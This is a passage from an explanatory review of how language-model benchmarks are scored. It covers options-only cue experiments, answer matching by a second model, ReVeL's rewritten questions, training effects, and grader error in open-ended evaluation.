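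Ovcharov ran GPT-5.6 and Sonnet 4.6 on LEXam's 1,655 four-option items. Without the question stem, both scored 22.8%, slightly below chance. With the stem, GPT-5.6 scored 80.8% and Sonnet 64.2%. No option is longer than 33 characters, and none states any law. Both question banks come from legal exams, so the format of the options seems to matter more than the subject, although comparing two benchmarks can't prove this.

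LEXam's low options-only score is weaker evidence than it looks, because the statements that might contain cues are now in the stem, which the options-only test hides. A model could still reject a statement because it sounds unlike real law, or because it contains "always", and eliminate every option that includes it. To check for this, a tester would have to hide the facts of the case and the question but leave the numbered statements visible. If models still chose the right combination, the cues would have moved from the options to the statements.

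## Is it better to drop the options altogether?

A model that never sees any options cannot match them with the stem, compare them or eliminate the implausible ones. Some researchers therefore think that better item-writing does not fix the underlying problem. Chandak and colleagues argue in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* that picking an answer from a list is a different and easier task than producing one, and that people mostly want models to produce answers. Scores usually fall without options, but it is less clear how much of the fall comes from shortcuts. Open-ended versions also have problems, because about half the questions in some large benchmarks make no sense without their options, and graders make mistakes.

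A model that can reliably tell whether a single answer is right can also choose from a list by checking each option in turn. The reverse doesn't hold, because a model choosing from a list can rely on one option being right. Producing an answer is usually harder than choosing one, though a question with very many right answers can be an exception.

### How much the options give away

To measure how much the options reveal, Chandak and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to pick the correct answer from the options alone, then tested it on items it had not trained on. The 34% on SuperGPQA mentioned earlier comes from this experiment.

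| Benchmark | Chance | Trained model, options only |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, second version | 50% | 83% |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 87% |
| GoldenSwag | 25% | 93% |
| MMLU | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 10% | 51% |

Two of these benchmarks still contain the cues despite being revised. GoldenSwag is the revision of HellaSwag, and the second version of TruthfulQA has only two options per question because the odd one out was often the correct answer in the first version.

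Some of the patterns are easy to see. In one MMLU-Pro question about the change in entropy of an expanding gas, nine options end in the unit "J/K" and the correct answer is "0" with no unit. But the trained model's scores are better evidence that the benchmarks contain such patterns than that other models use them. Without the training, Qwen3-4B scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone.

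### Answer matching

Chandak and colleagues propose a replacement that they call answer matching:

1. The model sees the question without options and answers in its own words.
2. A second model receives the question, the reply and a reference answer, which is the old key.
3. The second model decides whether the reply and the reference mean the same thing.

On the entropy question, Gemma 3 27B replied "2.89 J/K", which is the entropy change of the gas alone. It left out the surroundings, whose change cancels that of the gas. The matcher would mark this wrong. On the multiple-choice version, 2.89 is not among the options, so a model that got this answer would have reason to think again. Chandak and colleagues saw models first solve the problem freely, then try again or check the options one by one if none fitted.

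The researchers compared several ways of scoring Qwen2.5-7B on the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition problems whose answers a program can check by rule. They measured each method's agreement with the rule-based verdicts using Scott's π, which is (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ)/(1 − *P*ₑ), where *P*ₒ is the share of questions on which the two verdicts agree and *P*ₑ is the share expected by chance. A π of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

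| Scoring method | How it works | π |
|---|---|---|
| Matching by DeepSeek-V3 | Compares the reply with the reference | 0.98 |
| Matching by Qwen3-1.7B | The same, with a very small model | 0.97 |
| Judging by DeepSeek-V3 | Decides without a reference whether the reply is right | 0.72 |
| Options judged separately | The tested model must accept the key and reject every distractor | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | The tested model picks an option | 0.26 |
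| Cloze | Takes the option that the tested model finds the likeliest continuation | 0.07 |

Of the wrong verdicts from multiple choice, 85% marked the model correct on a question that it could not answer without the options. Judging the options separately gave an average accuracy of about 50%, close to the 52% for free answers. But the agreement between these two methods was π = 0.43, which means that they gave different verdicts on about 28% of the questions.

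Rules cannot check most answers written in words. In one study, two of the researchers graded about 800 replies per benchmark by hand for MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. Recent language models that checked replies against a reference answer, including small models, agreed with a human grader about as well as the two humans agreed with each other. Multiple-choice scoring and model judges without a reference answer agreed less well with the human grader.

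That is good evidence that a model can replace a human grader who has the reference answer. It is weaker evidence that open answers measure knowledge better than multiple choice. The study uses the correctness of the free reply as the ground truth, so multiple choice could not have come out as the better measure.

Averaged over 17 models, answer matching cost no more than multiple choice with DeepSeek-V3 as the matcher, and less with the smaller Llama 4 Scout. This is because models write longer replies when they have options to consider, and the matcher needs little text to compare two answers.

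### Rewriting the questions

Some questions cannot simply lose their options, such as "Which of the following statements is true?" Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, estimated that only 48.9% of a sample of MMLU-Pro and 44.1% of MMMU, a college-level test with images, would still work. Their system, ReVeL, therefore has a language model rewrite each question into one of four forms:

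| Form | Example | Grader |
|---|---|---|
| Number | The power a refrigerator needs, in kilowatts | Rule |
| Keyword | The maker of a pictured car, with "BMW" and its full name both accepted | Rule |
| Short free answer | The post Goya held when he made a certain work | Language model |
| List of verdicts | True or false for each of the old options | Rule |

Rules can grade between 70% and 96% of the rewritten questions, depending on the benchmark. Combining rules with a language model gave the right grade for 98.5% of 600 replies, compared with 97.3% for a language model alone.

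All the models scored lower on the rewritten questions. GPT-5's score fell from 84.6% to 67.6% on MMLU-Pro and from 79.2% to 59.5% on MMMU. Shortcuts don't explain the whole drop, because the fourth form keeps the options and makes the task harder. Random guessing gets a five-option question right one time in five, but gets five true-or-false verdicts all right only one time in 32. This form makes up a fifth of the rewritten MMLU-Pro questions and half of those in EMMA, a science test with images.

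Liu and colleagues also did the reverse, adding five plausible distractors to each question in SimpleQA, an open-ended test of facts. The models scored well above what they would have got by answering the same questions correctly as before and guessing among the six options on the rest. Either surface cues or partial knowledge could explain the excess, just as a person may recognise a name that they could not recall.

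### Training on multiple choice

ReVeL also gives some evidence on training. Liu and colleagues took two small models that can read images and gave them reinforcement learning on about 5,000 questions, either in the original multiple-choice form or as rewritten by ReVeL. These are average scores over four benchmarks:

| Training | 3B model, multiple choice | 3B model, open | 7B model, multiple choice | 7B model, open |
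|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.6% | 21.3% | 43.7% | 28.5% |
| Multiple-choice questions | 40.5% | 19.7% | 47.8% | 24.7% |
| Rewritten questions | 40.7% | 28.0% | 46.8% | 34.0% |

Training on multiple-choice questions raised multiple-choice scores by about four points but lowered scores on open questions by two to four. Training on rewritten questions raised both. This fits the account of spurious rewards in the section on distractors.

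However, the harm to open answers is uneven. In another comparison, Liu and colleagues used only questions that work without options. The 7B model lost 4.3 points on MMMU, but the other three results fell by less than a point. Some of the gain from rewritten questions may also come from practice, because the open test uses the same four forms as the training data.

### Right choices from wrong reasoning

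Scores alone cannot show whether a model reached its answer by sound reasoning. In *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways*, Song, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) gave five models 300 school mathematics problems and 300 logic puzzles as short-answer, multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, and had people read the models' reasoning.

The readers found that models sometimes chose the correct answer despite faulty reasoning. Some guessed, and others made a small calculation error and picked the nearest option, which happened to be correct. When the correct option was "Something else", a model with a wrong result could choose it because its own number was not on the list. The clearest case was Gemma 7B on true-or-false mathematics questions. It chose correctly 98% of the time when the answer was "true" and 10% of the time when it was "false",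 while its reasoning was right on 57% of the "true" questions and 46% of the "false" ones. It seems to have answered "true" almost regardless of the problem.

Options can also make a test underestimate what a model knows. Llama 3.2 1B solved 48% of the mathematics problems as short-answer questions but chose the right option on only 11% of the multiple-choice versions, even though its reasoning was right on 46% of them. For the other four models, adding options changed the mathematics score by −1 to +9 points when "Something else" was a wrong answer. The models are from 2024 and earlier, and current ones rarely fail to pick the option they have just worked out. Still, options help less with arithmetic than with facts, because a model can find the answer before it looks at the list.

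Later comparisons found larger gaps. In *LongAudioSpan* (2026), five commercial models answered the same questions about long recordings with and without answer options. In 19% of cases a model was right only with options, and in 6% only without them. This count leaves out another 39% of cases, where the open answers were partly correct. On one question, all five models gave the right answer without options, but four of them chose a more dramatic distractor when given options.

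Options can also hide a faulty answer key. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) compares choosing an option with computing the answer. An audit found defects in the keys of 19 of 67 question templates. Removing those templates raised computed scores by 6 to 18 points but multiple-choice scores by only 2 to 6, since a model can still select the wrong answer given in the key when it appears in a list. After this removal and a correction for guessing, the gap between the two formats was still 12 to 27 points.

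Researchers disagree about whether removing the options changes how models rank. Chandak and colleagues found that several models changed places on GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro. GPT models tended to climb, while Gemma 3 27B fell on MMLU-Pro. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) found no change in the order of six models on 850 news items, although they scored 86.9% with options and 70–71% without them. Weaker models gained more from the options, 22 points for GPT-4o mini compared with 11 for Gemini 3 Pro. A change of order is less likely among six models than among the 17 that Chandak and colleagues ranked.

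### Formats in between

A tester can keep the options but stop a model from comparing them, most simply by asking about each one separately. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) describes a test of this on a model called Jev. Adding irrelevant options, up to 128 in total, hardly changed its yes-or-no judgements. But taking the option with the strongest "yes" was only 78.5% accurate, even with full credit for every tie, compared with 85.4% when Jev chose from the whole list. Comparing options helps models with partial knowledge as well as models that use cues, so this format removes some of both advantages.

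Other tests have several correct options per question. In the Virology Capabilities Test, for example, the solver must select every correct statement in a list and none of the wrong ones. Its questions also come in single-answer and open-ended versions. Ho and Berg (2025) note in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* that the several-answer version was harder for models than either of these. Guessing rarely works in the several-answer version, since five statements allow 32 combinations.

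When a question has several right answers, a low score partly reflects trouble judging how many options to choose, as well as difficulty with the subject. *SATA-BENCH* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) tested 27 models on 1,604 such questions, and the best model got 41.8% exactly right. Most models chose too few options, perhaps because most of their practice questions had one answer. For three models, stating the number of correct options raised the average score from 33% to 54%.

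Neither format stops keyword matching, because a program can still accept every statement that shares words with the stem, as it could with the numbered statements in LEXam's stems.

Longer lists mainly reduce lucky guesses and elimination. In *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options*, Lee and Son (2026) had models find the one misspelled sentence among as many as 100 Korean sentences. They found that strong scores on short lists can overstate competence and that unsure models tend to pick early options. When Eltahir and colleagues pooled the options of several MMLU-Pro questions, Gemini 3.8 Flash fell only from 89.8% to 88.6%, while GPT-5 lost 17 points on ReVeL's version of the benchmark. The models and questions differ, but the contrast suggests that weak distractors explain little of the gap for strong models. More of it may come from having to recall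 an answer instead of recognising it, or from the rewriting and grading.

### What goes wrong with open answers

Many multiple-choice questions have more than one correct answer once the options are removed, so they don't work as open-ended questions. Chandak and colleagues had a model discard unsuitable MMLU-Pro questions, but of 800 that remained, human graders accepted only 493 as specific enough and having a single answer. Law, psychology and history lost the most, so the open-ended version also tests a different mix of subjects.

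Grading also introduces errors, usually by rejecting correct answers. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), exact word matching rejected 48 of 115 correct answers and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones. A looser rule, which checked whether either the model's answer or the reference answer contained the other, rejected 19 correct answers and accepted two wrong ones. Language models grade more accurately but can still be too strict. On the legal questions in *Beyond Case Law* (2026), people judged 72.0% of GPT-4o's answers correct, while a model grader accepted only 62.1%. This ten-point difference is due entirely to grading and is as large as some of the gaps that researchers attribute to multiple choice.

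An LLM grader's strictness can also depend on a few words in the prompt. Habibullah, Alshoibi and Alshiekh (2026), in *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, graded a computer-science exam with many models. The best setup was off by 1.64 points out of 35 on average, while two human graders differed by 2.61. A short instruction to be a strict grader moved 14 of 17 open models far from the human marks.

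Grader error does not explain every gap between multiple-choice and open-ended scores. *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* (2026) matched each open-ended answer about a video to the closest option so that its wording would not count against it, but this closed only part of the gap.

Open-answer questions can also be too easy to pass. If the cucumber question is asked without its options, a model might reply that the salt draws the water out, and a grader would probably accept this as matching "Water moves out of the cells towards the saltier surface". But somebody who thinks that salt enters the cells and pushes the water out would give the same reply. The refined distractor would have exposed that mistake. A tester could ask for a fuller explanation, but then the grader has to judge reasoning, which is harder than comparing two short answers.

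### The case for repair

In *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs*, Balepur and colleagues argue for keeping multiple choice in a smaller role. Some real tasks, such as ranking search results or judging which of two replies is better, are choices among given answers, so a multiple-choice test resembles them. But they estimate that such tasks make up only about 7% of what people ask ChatGPT, so they agree that benchmarks overuse the format.

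For tests that keep the options, they recommend methods from education. Writers can check items against the rules of Haladyna and others, and one source should write both the key and the distractors so that their style doesn't differ. A penalty for wrong answers can discourage guessing. With four options, deducting a third of a point per wrong answer gives a random guesser an expected score of ¼ − ¾ × ⅓ = 0. But the penalty doesn't stop a model from using a reliable cue, because a model that follows one is seldom wrong.

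Item response theory, another of their suggestions, estimates each test-taker's ability, each item's difficulty, and how well each item separates strong test-takers from weak ones. An item that weak models get right and strong ones miss probably has a fault, so testers can remove it. This would catch wrong keys, but it could miss the cues in the Ukrainian judges' exam. Stronger models were better at using those cues, so items containing them would separate strong models from weak ones and appear sound.

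Balepur and colleagues recommend using open-ended versions of questions alongside multiple choice, as well as a format in which the model picks an option and justifies it. In their example, a model wrongly chooses "fuel" when asked what heat, light and sound are all forms of, but its explanation calls them forms of energy, which shows that it knows the answer. Grading explanations is still difficult, and they expect it to need new measures of quality.

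Chandak and colleagues also do not want to discard multiple-choice scores yet. They did not test whether a model could exploit the matcher, for example by giving a vague reply or several answers at once. Until someone does, they suggest reporting multiple-choice results alongside answer-matching results, so that a model that does well only under answer matching arouses suspicion.
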